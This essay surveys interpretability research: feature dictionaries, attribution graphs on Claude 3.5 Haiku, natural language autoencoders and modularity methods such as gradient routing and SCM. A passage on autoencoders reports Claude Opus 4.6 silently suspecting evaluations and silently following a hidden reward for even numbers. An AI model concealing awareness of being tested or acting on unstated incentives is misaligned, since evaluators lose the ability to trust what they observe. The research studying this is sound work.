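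In feature splitting, a dictionary divides a feature into entries that are too specific. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general entry stops activating on cases that a specific entry covers. In the example, the entry for pointy ears is inactive for German shepherds, so an accurate label for it would be "pointy ears, except with a long muzzle". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

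They also looked for feature splitting in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and searched for a feature active on all twelve. They found none, and the features became less general as the dictionaries grew. A larger dictionary can therefore capture more of the network but be less useful at the level of detail a researcher wants.

The triangle also shows how two training runs could end with different dictionaries. If there is only one spare entry, and German shepherds and cats are equally common, an entry for "pointy ears and slit pupils" would lower the loss as much as the one for "pointy ears and a long muzzle". The random starting weights might decide which one training produces. A dictionary entry is therefore evidence that a content may have its own vehicle, but other ways of dividing up the same activations may fit equally well.

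### From Dallas to Austin

A dictionary lists which features are active, but not how they produce an answer. Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs are meant to show this. They rely on a cross-layer transcoder, another variant of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, rather than reproducing the input as a sparse autoencoder does, so its features can take the MLP's place. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

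Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have identified Texas as the state containing Dallas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers first built a version of the model for this one prompt, replacing the MLPs with the transcoder. They kept the attention patterns from the original run, which determine how information moves between words. They also added back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. With these corrections, it gives exactly the same output as the original.

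Once the attention patterns are fixed, each feature's direct effect on another is simple to calculate:

contribution of feature s to feature t = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the strength of feature s and wₛₜ is the total weight of the paths from s to t. If a Texas feature had a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.3 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it would contribute 0.6. These contributions are the arrows of the graph. A full graph can have millions of them, so a program removes the parts with little influence on the answer. By default this leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

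In the finished graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate features that promote saying the name of a capital. The Texas and say-a-capital features together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to reason in two steps and use a shortcut at the same time.

The graph describes the version with the transcoder, so the researchers tested it by changing the same features in the original model.

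| Change | Result in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | Say-a-capital features weaken, but Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a second graph, for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Swapping them in for the Texas features gave the most informative result in the table. It shows that the Texas features have their own causal role and that features can recombine, since the say-a-capital features worked with California as they had with Texas. Recombination has limits, because some replacements that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

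It is less clear what the Texas features refer to. One of them responds to law and government in Texas, which has little to do with this prompt. "Texas" is a reasonable name for the group, but the researchers chose both the name and which features to include.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from these successes. Several groups have since re-implemented the method for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, according to Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability tools.

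One source of failure is reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of 21.7% for their largest transcoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an average of 235 features active per token. On a smaller, 18-layer model, the error was 11.5%. When they ran the smaller model using the transcoder's features without error nodes, its most likely next word matched the original model's on only half of a set of test prompts. On a disguised request for malicious code, almost everything in the graph at the disguised words was an error node, so nobody could trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused.

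The graphs have another gap because they treat attention patterns as fixed. The researchers asked the model when World War II ended and offered three dates, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributed the answer "B" largely to a feature for text that follows "(b)". This is correct but doesn't explain how the model selected 1945, because that selection happened in the attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns too.

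A transcoder can also predict the right activations using different steps from the model's own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on a small logical model whose workings were known. The transcoder could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps while still matching the model's behaviour, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. Ameisen and colleagues found a possible example in a prompt about Copenhagen. A transcoder that worked one layer at a time showed a path of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version reduced them all to features in the first layer.

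This bias makes graphs look shallower than the computation is, so it doesn't count much against the Dallas result, where an extra step appeared. It is a bigger problem for anyone who concludes from a short graph that a model took no intermediate steps.

### Explicit for the network or for the researcher

In the Dallas example, the later layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to the Texas features without the transcoder, so the content was already close to explicit for the network, at least on this prompt. It was far from explicit for the researchers, who needed a dictionary of 30 million features, as well as labels and manual grouping, to read it. Even with these tools, an experienced reader usually needs an hour or two to get the overall picture from a graph.

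In the small classifier, by contrast, a lookup table makes slit pupils explicit for a researcher, but the output unit only computes a weighted sum, so it can't separate slit from round pupils any better than a linear probe can. The lookup table has added a computation that the next stage of the network doesn't have.

Interpretability tools sometimes translate a code that the network already uses and sometimes carry out computation that the network never does, so they don't always turn implicit content into explicit content. Reading the content isn't enough to tell these cases apart, but intervening on it can help by showing whether later stages respond as its label predicts.

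### Computation without a list of features

Researchers have found many features, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond to particular contents. The strong feature hypothesis goes further and holds that everything a network computes consists of such features interacting, and that each feature has a meaning someone could state. If this is true, a large enough dictionary of features would completely describe the network.

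One objection is that a longer list does not always explain more. A dictionary with one entry for every training example could reconstruct all of them perfectly without showing what they have in common. Another objection is that some items may matter only inside a procedure. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't stand for anything in the program's input or output. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activated a feature that worked like this counter would probably find no label for it.

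The most fundamental objection follows from Dennett's point that a system can have know-how without representing what it knows. Suppose a chess program compares two moves by exploring thousands of continuations and averaging the results. The two averages are explicit, but the reason one is higher is spread across the whole search and not represented in any single item.

Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to fall between these cases. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found features that respond to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promote answers ending in 5. Other features represented the rough size of the answer. Almost no feature represented the full answer until the last layers. Features serve as vehicles for the partial results, but the researchers found none that represents how to add. In Davies's terms, the model may have tacit knowledge of a rule such as "6 plus 9 ends in 5", because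 the same features are used in many sums.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They reason that a network can handle new cases only if it has picked up some regularity in its training data, and that this regularity must be present as structure inside the network. An explanation can therefore be right or wrong about a network's internal structure as well as its outputs.

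They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. The transcoder that replaced a chain of steps with a sum would meet only the first standard.

The second standard is too easy to meet by itself, however, because a complete copy of the network matches every activation and explains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation to be a compression that helps someone understand. Such a compression may not exist for a given network. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which they present as a conjecture, is that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise.

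Their view is compatible with much of the case against the strong feature hypothesis, since they do not assume that features are directions. An explanation could describe a search procedure instead. The disagreement is about how much of a network has any short description. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, expects networks to capture real regularities but to spread them over many locally reliable fragments, which often don't match the natural variables of the subject. Haiku's methods for addition fit this account quite well. The 21.7% reconstruction error doesn't establish how much of the network has a short description, because the missing part could be undiscovered features or computation that no dictionary would capture.

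### From active concepts to whole propositions

Even a perfect list of active features would not show whether the model treats a claim as true. If features for Dallas, Texas and "capital" are active, the model might be treating "Dallas is in Texas" as true, treating it as false, or merely processing a question about it. Network A's hidden pattern for "Fish have legs" was ambiguous in the same way.

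In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes that researchers aim to identify propositional attitudes. These states combine an attitude with a whole proposition, such as believing that Dallas is in Texas or wanting a user to be satisfied. Chalmers sets a challenge called thought logging, which is to build a system that takes the facts about an AI system's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, and lists the AI system's attitudes over time. The log could include degrees of belief and desire and, where possible, the mechanism responsible for each attitude.

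Since a system might have endlessly many standing beliefs, the log could be limited to active attitudes, such as judgments the system is currently making. This would avoid the problem that Ramsey and colleagues found in the weights. But the log would still need to show two things that features with one-word labels don't: how concepts combine, as DISCOVER shows for words and their roles, and which attitude the system takes towards the result.

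### Translating activations into sentences

One method comes closer to this because its output is sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two modified copies of a language model. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation vector in place of a word and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to reproduce the vector from that description alone. The verbalizer is a separately trained model, so its descriptions are not the original model's reports about itself.

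Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The researchers measure accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean vector)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean. To get readable text, they first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each vector. This gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models.

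When the researchers repeated the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse, changed related words to match, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time. The descriptions therefore contain something that affects the model, but they don't capture its plan precisely.

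Another experiment involved something closer to a belief. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions did mention the reward, and changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in them produced an edit that made odd answers much more common.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the descriptions capture a belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited state might instead be a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards a certain output. They are right that the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, since each would produce the same change. The experiment identifies the content fairly well but not the attitude, which Chalmers's log would have to record.

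### Checking whether the sentences are true

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "a book about Spain" whenever it received the classifier's values for a cat, and the reconstructor learned to turn that phrase back into 1.1 and 0.1. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false. This is the main objection of Šekrst and Geld, who say that a sentence can identify a state without explaining what the state does.

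*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows that the problem occurs in practice. The experimenters trained a verbalizer and reconstructor for the open model Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way, then trained another pair whose starting descriptions were deliberately false. The final reconstruction scores were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68. Claude Opus 4.8 checked the descriptions against the original text and judged 7.6% of the normal verbalizer's claims accurate, compared with 0.7% of the other's. The normal verbalizer had started at 21%, so training for better reconstruction made its descriptions less accurate.

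The false descriptions still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of the result. A pair trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which is about the last word, scored 0.67. Qwen2.5-7B is also small, and the experimenters used little training data. For Claude Opus 4.6, they report that 64% of the verbalizer's claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of its claims about people or things the text mentioned and 24% of its claims about details.

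Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French barely worsened reconstruction, so the descriptions probably don't rely on a hidden code in the wording. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were more often true. The most convincing evidence came from outside the method, in the model's training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user to be a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language.

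All the accuracy figures concern claims about the text, because those are the claims someone can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to detect when Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. Such suspicions appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced one. The rate fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that only tracks how artificial a prompt looks would behave the same way. This is the watermark problem again, and it is easier to overlook when the description is a fluent sentence than when it is a vague label.

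Another worry is that a verbalizer might guess the nearby text and rewrite it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three versions of the same model, each with its own secret word, received the same text. The same verbalizer gave a different answer for each version, so the difference must have come from the activations.

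*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a single language model that puts the activations of several other models into words. Adding a new model can require training only a small adapter, which converts that model's activations into vectors that the shared model can take as input. The adapter serves as the key that a second program would need to use the cat-and-dog classifier's hidden values. The researchers could train it from examples after the original network had finished training, without dividing that network into modules.

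## Whether dividing a network gives its parts a meaning

Adapters and feature dictionaries leave the original network as it is. Another approach changes the network so that training produces parts people can study one at a time. Minsky's insulated agencies are an early version of this idea. The approach depends on a link between structural modularity and functional specialisation. A network has structural modularity if its units form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. It has functional specialisation if each group does an identifiable job that the others don't do. Builders can impose structural modularity fairly easily, but functional specialisation often doesn't follow.

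### Measuring how divided a network is

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measure structural modularity by the share of squared weights that lie inside groups:

C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

For example, a layer with four input units and four output units can be divided into two groups. Group A contains the first two inputs and the first two outputs, and group B contains the rest.

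| | Output 1 (A) | Output 2 (A) | Output 3 (B) | Output 4 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 (A) | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Input 2 (A) | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Input 3 (B) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 4 (B) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The squares of the eight inside weights add up to 8, and the squares of the eight cross weights add up to 0.08. C is therefore 8/8.08, or about 0.99. If all 16 weights were equal, C would be 0.5, which is also the average for random weights in two equal groups. With k equal groups, this baseline is 1/k.

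C depends on how the units are grouped. If we grouped unit 1 with unit 3 and unit 2 with unit 4 in this layer, C would fall to 0.5, even with the same weights. A low score may therefore mean only that nobody has found the right grouping.

A high score has a more serious limitation, because C does not depend on what the units respond to. Suppose inputs 1 and 3 both register pointy ears, and inputs 2 and 4 both register a long muzzle. For a German shepherd, which has both, every output is 1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.2. The four outputs are equal for every animal, so the two groups do the same job. If inputs 3 and 4 registered slit pupils and whiskers instead, the groups would carry mostly different information, but C would still be 0.99. A high C therefore shows that someone could study each group almost in isolation, but not that the groups have different meanings.

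### What ordinary training produces

Large layers have too many possible groupings to try them all, so researchers use spectral clustering, an algorithm that divides a graph where its connections are few or weak. Golechha's team applied it to a network trained to classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With two groups, C was only about 0.6, which by this measure means that ordinary training leaves the groups highly entangled.

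Weakly separated groups might still have different jobs. Hod, Filan and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), extending a clustering method from earlier work by Filan's team. They grouped neurons using either the weights alone or how strongly the neurons' activations were correlated. They measured how much accuracy fell when they removed each group, and how consistently the group's neurons responded to the same image features. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

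The groups were unusually important more often than chance would predict, but on average they were not always more important than random groups. Their neurons also shared features more than random neurons did, but these features did not correspond to the classes. For example, a group might detect something that many classes have in common, and a person would still have to identify what it is.

The answer also depends on how researchers define a group. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange et al. compared methods that group units by the information they receive from the input with those that group them by their effect on the output. Methods of the same kind usually agreed, but there was little agreement between the two kinds. Units that carry similar information may therefore contribute to different results, and a network need not have one correct division into modules.

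### Searching for functions instead of groups

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from a function and looked for the weights responsible for it. They froze a trained network's weights and learned a mask that keeps or removes each one. They trained the mask to maintain good performance on one task while removing weights that the task did not need. The remaining weights were the candidate module for that task.

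One of their networks learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input indicated which operation to perform. The masks for addition and multiplication shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in between. The network had partly separated the two functions without being explicitly trained to do so.

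Another network had to compute both a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. It learned addition twice instead of reusing one module for both. The masks for the two sums shared few weights, and when the researchers removed every weight in the mask for a + b from a simple feedforward network, its accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 20%, while its accuracy on c + d was still 94%.

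This result matters for symbolic content, since a symbol is supposed to be reusable. The label "addition" would fit each module, but neither was the network's general procedure for adding. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because a standard network has to use weights both to transform information and to send it to the right place. Sending new numbers to an existing module without changing how they are represented requires a special pattern of weights.

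The team found a similar lack of reuse in networks that translated commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They trained a mask on examples that included "jump" alone but never combined with other words. These examples were still enough to work out the rules for combining words. Yet in one network the mask removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action, so the network had apparently used those weights for particular combinations.

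In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for modules that handle parts of a single task. In one experiment, a network was given four images and had to pick the odd one out. Three showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. The network could solve the task by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, or by learning a template for the combination.

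Lepori's team trained a mask to find the weights for "inside", then tested both the selected weights and the network without them. If the network had a separate module for "inside", the selected weights should do better on cases that depend on "inside" than on those that depend on "touching", and the rest of the network should show the reverse. They ran similar tests on number and grammatical agreement, using image networks and the language model BERT-Small.

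The results mostly went in the predicted direction, and some were clear for both parts of a task. But in a task that combined number with touching, the network seemed to have a compact module for touching, while its processing of number seemed more spread out. Pretraining the language model on general text made its modules more consistent, but pretraining the image networks did not clearly help.

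Like powerful probes, masks can create the function they are supposed to find. Even a network with random weights can contain a subset that performs a task well, and training a mask searches for such subsets. Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated their tests on random networks. All but three of their sets of results differed significantly from these controls. Their study is good evidence that ordinary training can produce separate parts for some subtasks, but they had to choose those subtasks in advance.

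Later research on language models has found clearer signs of reuse, such as the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses in many different sums. These features are patterns of activation that can share units, so a method that assigns each unit to one group could miss them. The weak clusters in ordinary networks therefore do not show that those networks lack separate contents.

### When separate wiring leads to separate jobs

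In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a network with two modules and varied the number of connections between them. Each module received an image of a handwritten digit. The network had to return one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could recognise its own digit and send the other module only a single bit, indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

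They measured structural modularity with Q, a standard measure from the study of networks. Q is the share of connections that lie inside modules, minus the share expected if the connections were random. Suppose each module has n neurons and all n² possible internal connections, and a fraction p of the possible connections between the modules exist in each direction. There are then 2n² connections inside modules and 2pn² between them, so the inside share is 1/(1 + p). With two equal modules, the expected share is one half, which gives

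Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

If every possible connection exists, Q is 0. At p = 0.1 it is 0.41, at p = 0.01 it is 0.49, and with no cross connections it reaches its maximum of 0.5.

By two of Béna and Goodman's three measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q was above 0.49. For their modules of 100 neurons, that meant keeping fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections between them in each direction. The third measure, which used weight masks, rose earlier but did not increase much until Q was around 0.4. Even in a task designed for two specialists, a network could have a moderately high Q and little or no specialisation.

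Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, identified conditions that make specialisation more likely, including separable subtasks. When the two digits were often the same, knowing one provided much information about the other, and the modules specialised less.

Scarce resources can also lead modules to specialise. When each module received only its own digit, the number of connections between modules affected specialisation most. When both modules received both digits, module size had the largest effect, and the modules specialised when one alone had too few neurons to recognise both digits. Separate inputs, a narrow layer before the output and a shared output layer also encouraged specialisation.

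Specialisation could also change while the network processed a single pair of digits. If the modules had many connections between them, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate. A label such as "the module for the left digit" might therefore be accurate at one step and misleading at the next. These networks are too small to show what happens in a large language model, but they are a counterexample to the general claim that separately wired modules always do separate jobs.

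A builder can also aim at specialisation directly. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) describes networks that learn to reduce the information two groups of units share. On a memory task with two independent channels, this made the groups specialise. Without this reduction, units responded to a mixture of the two channels, even though the task was easy to divide.

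### Penalising connections between groups

The most direct way to train for structural modularity is to reward a high C. Golechha and colleagues divided layers into four equal groups and trained networks to minimise

loss = ordinary prediction error − λC

where λ sets the importance of keeping the groups separate. The groups were arbitrary blocks of neighbouring units, so any differences in their jobs had to come from training.

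The effect on performance varied. A small transformer learned to add numbers perfectly with every component fully divided. But when the researchers trained Gemma, a language model, to answer chemistry questions, the divided version did worse than the ordinary one.

The test for specialisation was to switch off one group at a time, then every group except one. A group is necessary for a class if the network fails on that class without it, and sufficient if it can recognise the class alone. In the divided CIFAR-10 network, one group was both necessary and sufficient for trucks, as a truck module would be, but groups in the ordinary network also specialised in particular classes. In both versions of Gemma, the groups hardly specialised by type of chemistry question.

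The penalty did make the computation easier to trace. The researchers removed connections that did not contribute to recognising a class and counted the parameters in the circuit that remained. On average, this circuit had about 61% more parameters in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network than in the divided one. The penalty acted on only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, so losing those parameters can't explain most of the difference. Training must also have reorganised the remaining computation.

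A smaller circuit gives a researcher fewer connections to inspect, but it doesn't label any of them. Golechha and colleagues conclude that their modules did not bring the interpretability benefits they had expected. They suggest that the modules may have been the wrong size for the network's real subtasks.

Separating groups also limits superposition. The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If ten dimensions had room for 100 such directions, 20 would have room for about 10,000, but two separate groups of ten would have room for only 200. Having fewer possible directions could make features easier to search for, but it could also force a network to drop some rare features.

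### Penalising long connections

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle let training choose the groups. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), they give each neuron a position on a plane and make long connections more expensive than short ones. Leaving out an adjustable constant, the penalty for one connection is

log(distance × size of weight + 1)

At a distance of 1, two weights of size 1 have a total penalty of 1.39, while a single weight of size 2 has a penalty of 1.10. The penalty therefore favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. During training, neurons within a layer also swap positions whenever this lowers the penalty, so neurons that work together can move closer.

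The method extends earlier work by Ziming Liu and colleagues to networks that learn by trial and error. Soligo's team trained networks to move through small grids, either to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles or to go to the correct one of two keys. As the penalty increased, the networks divided into one module for horizontal movement and another for vertical. In a three-dimensional grid, they formed a third module for the extra axis. The coordinates for each axis ended up near the actions for moving along it.

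This moderately lowered the networks' success rate, but the modules had better labels than Golechha's groups, since "horizontal movement" describes both a module's inputs and its outputs. Soligo and colleagues also changed weights in the trained networks to check what each module did. In the task with two keys, both movement modules still used the identity of the correct key, even under a strong penalty, because neither could work without it.

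These tasks were unusually easy to divide because each axis had its own coordinates and actions. The result fits Béna and Goodman's finding that specialisation depends on separable subtasks. It is weaker evidence that the same penalty would produce meaningful modules in a task such as ordinary conversation, where the parts are less obvious.

In a related approach, weight-sparse transformers are trained with most of their weights at exactly zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. This makes paths through the network easier to follow, but the connections need not form groups. In the four-by-four layer, for example, suppose each output keeps one weight from each group and all the remaining weights are 1. Half of the weights are then zero, but C is only 0.5. Sparsity may also reduce performance, because a network with the same number of units has fewer weights to use.

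### Choosing where a network learns

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets the builder decide which part of a network learns from which examples. The network processes each example normally, but a mask then blocks some of the changes that backpropagation would make to the weights. Suppose a cat example would change a weight in group A by 0.04 and a weight in group B by 0.02. If the builder has routed cats to group A, only the weight in group A changes.

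In one experiment, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed them. The researchers routed the digits 0 to 4 to the top 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the bottom 16. A network trained on only one set of digits can also reconstruct the other set quite well, so routing alone might leave information about every digit in both halves. The researchers therefore added a penalty on the total magnitude of the 32 numbers.

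They checked the result by training a separate decoder on each half. The decoder trained on the bottom half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is strong evidence that the information is in the intended half. The complete code still allowed good reconstruction of all ten digits.

The team also trained a 303-million-parameter language model and, in 13 of its 20 layers, routed the word "California" to the first number in the residual stream. After training, increasing this one number made the model write about California. The number had its own causal role, and anyone who knew about the routing could find it without a dictionary.

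But its meaning was broader than the label. The words most closely aligned with it included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, none of which the researchers had routed. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It is useful when someone wants to confine dangerous knowledge to one region but has labelled only some of the relevant texts, because related knowledge may end up there too. But a program that took the number to mean "California" would sometimes be wrong. Choosing where content goes doesn't fully determine what that part of the network will represent.

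In another experiment, the team trained a small model on children's stories and routed parts of any story about a forest to extra neurons, which they later deleted. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed more of the model's ability to handle such stories than discarding the labelled ones before training did. Deleting the neurons also caused some general damage, which the team repaired with a little further training on the other stories.

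### Experts and routers

Mixtures of experts are the best-known modular design for large networks. An expert is a group of parameters within a layer, and a small component called a router selects which experts process each input. If a layer has eight experts of equal size and uses one for each input, it performs an eighth of the computation that all eight would require. Engineers mainly use this design to add parameters without a matching increase in computation.

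This purpose doesn't require the experts to have meaningful functions. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) point out in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* that a network can have separate modules and still represent information redundantly. A router might divide inputs by subject or by some property that nobody would think to name.

A builder can instead assign each expert its job. Cloud and colleagues describe an earlier language model in which each expert learned from one domain of text. Disabling an expert made the model behave roughly as if it had never trained on that domain. Each expert's label came from its training data, so the result does not show that a router would learn the same domains without being given them.

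Rossigneux and Haroun trained a small image classifier with a learned router to compare with their own method. With four experts, the choice of expert contained a fair amount of information about the image's class, and accuracy was 57.6%. With 16 experts, the choice was more informative, but accuracy fell to 51.0%. The experts in this small network divided up an existing layer, whereas experts in large models usually add capacity, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about large models.

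### Modules that compete for images

Rossigneux and Haroun's own method, Sparse Competitive Modules (SCM), divides a layer into groups and measures how strongly each group responds to an image. It keeps the group with the strongest response active and sets the others to zero, without a separate router. The same rule applies during training and use, so each group has to learn to work without the rest of its layer.

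The method turns the strengths of the responses into probabilities and adds two terms to the training loss. Both use entropy, which measures how evenly probabilities are spread:

H(q) = −Σ qₖ log qₖ

routing loss = (average entropy for each image) − (entropy of average usage)

Here qₖ is the probability of choosing group k. Lowering the first term makes the choice for each image more decisive. The second term rewards the network for using all the groups across a batch of images. Without it, a group that was slightly better at the start could receive more images, learn more from them and eventually be chosen for nearly all of them.

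Two images and two groups show how the terms work together.

| Behaviour | Image 1 | Image 2 | Average entropy | Entropy of average usage | Routing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| One group dominates | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Groups divide the images | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.69 | −0.37 |

Only the last behaviour lowers the loss. But the loss would be just as low if the groups divided images by brightness instead of subject, because neither of its terms involves classes. So the ordinary classification loss has to make some divisions more useful than others.

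In their main experiment, Rossigneux and Haroun used ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and divided one layer of 512 units into four groups. In the version used for most experiments, groups could also compete for units, with a fixed limit on their total width. They compared SCM with ordinary training and with the weight-clustering penalty from Golechha's team, measuring how much knowing the most active group reduced uncertainty about the image's class.

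| Method | Accuracy | Information about the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.77% | 0.036 |
| Weight clustering | 57.67% | 0.049 |
| SCM | 57.84% | 0.649 |

SCM's choice of group contained about 13 times as much information about the class as the most active group did under weight clustering. Rossigneux and Haroun's introduction describes clustering as harmful to accuracy, but in this table it reduces accuracy only slightly more than SCM does. The important difference is that clustering, which controlled the wiring, did not give the groups clearly different classes. SCM left the weights free and controlled how the network used the groups.

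The comparison with ordinary training is less informative. Nothing in ordinary training pushes a network to organise its contents around the four blocks the experimenters chose. Its low score doesn't rule out specialised groups that cut across those blocks, or specialised directions of the kind that sparse autoencoders are used to find.

The SCM score is also modest in absolute terms. On the same scale, a choice among four groups could convey at most log 4, or about 1.39, and identifying one of 100 equally common classes would take log 100, or about 4.61. At the SCM score, knowing the group provides about 14% of the information needed to name the class.

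### Dogs, vehicles and finer divisions

Related classes tended to share a group in SCM. After training, Rossigneux and Haroun checked this using broad ImageNet categories, such as dogs and vehicles. Classes from the same category shared a group about three times as often as they would by chance. The routing terms never used these categories, so the network must have learned the similarities while training to classify the images.

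They then trained separate networks with 4, 8 and 16 groups to see whether the smaller groups were subdivisions of the larger ones. Of the pairs of classes that shared a group in the four-group network, 28% also shared one in the eight-group network, compared with 14% expected by chance. Under weight clustering, 22% did, slightly below the 24% expected by chance for that method.

In a perfect hierarchy, each group of 25 classes would split into groups of 12 and 13, and about 48% of the pairs would stay together. SCM's score was less than halfway from chance to that figure. Some broad distinctions recur when a network is retrained with more groups, but the exact boundaries change.

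SCM lost little accuracy in several other tests. With 16 groups, it reached 56.8%, compared with 51.0% for the learned router. On two larger architectures, its accuracy was within a percentage point of ordinary training, and sometimes higher. Dividing the first of the classifier's three hidden fully connected layers reduced accuracy more than dividing the later ones, probably because many classes still depended on the same general features at that stage.

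Another comparison shows why the groups have to train separately. Rossigneux and Haroun kept the two routing terms but left every group active during training. The strongest group still contained information about the class, but the network performed much worse when only that group was active, because the groups had come to depend on one another. Someone looking only at which group responded most strongly might have labelled one of them "dogs" without realising that it couldn't recognise dogs on its own.

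### Removing a module

In a more demanding test, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that was most often strongest for it. They then removed each group in turn and compared the accuracy lost on that group's classes with the accuracy lost on all the others. The effective number of groups in the table measures how evenly the classes were divided among the groups, with a maximum of four.

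| Method | Layer | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Effective number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCM | Second | 22.4 points | 11.4 points | 3.99 |
| Weight clustering | Second | 37.4 points | 15.5 points | 2.48 |
| Ordinary training | Second | 32.2 points | 21.6 points | 3.39 |
| SCM | Third | 27.3 points | 9.2 points | 3.99 |
| Weight clustering | Third | 24.5 points | 10.6 points | 1.71 |
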